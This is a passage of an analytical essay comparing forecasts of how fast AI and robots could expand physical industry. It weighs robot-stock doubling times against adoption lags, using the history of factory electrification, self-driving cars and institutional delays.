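In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought reached nearly the same doubling time as Binder. They describe two stages before any exotic technology arrives. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots do the physical work, and the stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year.

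The one-year figure is for a system in which robots can already do all the work, so it excludes the years spent building the first ones. Output of robots of all types now doubles about every three years, according to Denain and Rivière, though makers are responding to current demand. The tenfold rise in the first stage depends more on how quickly new capacity arrives. Binder's figures suggest that running existing plants every hour of the week would roughly double their output. The rest would have to come from new equipment or new methods, and the lead times for both are in dispute.

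Gradient Updates (2026), an opinion newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, questions the stronger claim that the world would become unrecognisable within a few years of AI taking over AI research. It quotes Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technologies radically faster than people could. Most of the lead times in the earlier chapters apply only to getting thousands of machines into operation, which is a separate achievement from inventing one quickly.

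Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the main delays occur outside the factory. They see AI as a "normal technology" that will spread over decades, as electricity did. *Lab vs. Life*, a summary of their argument by another writer, lists four steps: inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to use them, and adapting organisations and laws. The later steps depend on the earlier ones, and experience from real use feeds back into research. Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades because the systems had to learn on the road.

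His other example is the electrification of factories, which resembles the problem of redesign. Early owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts, so they gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work, which often meant building a new factory. That change came several decades after the first power stations.

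Robot factories could avoid part of this delay, since their owners would design them for robots from the start. They would still have to deal with institutions that change slowly, such as the utilities that audit new transformer suppliers and the agencies that review American fabs. An AI system that thinks faster can do little about the delays these institutions cause unless they change.

Binder answers that slow adoption would delay the boom but not prevent it, and that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. He also argues that if only people can do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. Moving workers can raise the quantity of output, but it doesn't shorten a sequence of steps. For example, twenty inspectors can't finish a 1,000-hour test in 50 hours.

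Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely one is. This assessment seems fair for the calculation of the maximum rate, which assumes that nearly everyone wants to grow as fast as physics and existing methods allow. If the owners reinvested only half their output, the doubling time would be 20 months even before counting lags.

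The two sides also disagree about whether the delays should remain. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems and should stay there, even if AI learns to improve itself, because they give people time to respond to risks. Binder expects competition to wear those limits down. In an economy that doubles every year, a country that starts two years after its rival has a quarter of the rival's output.
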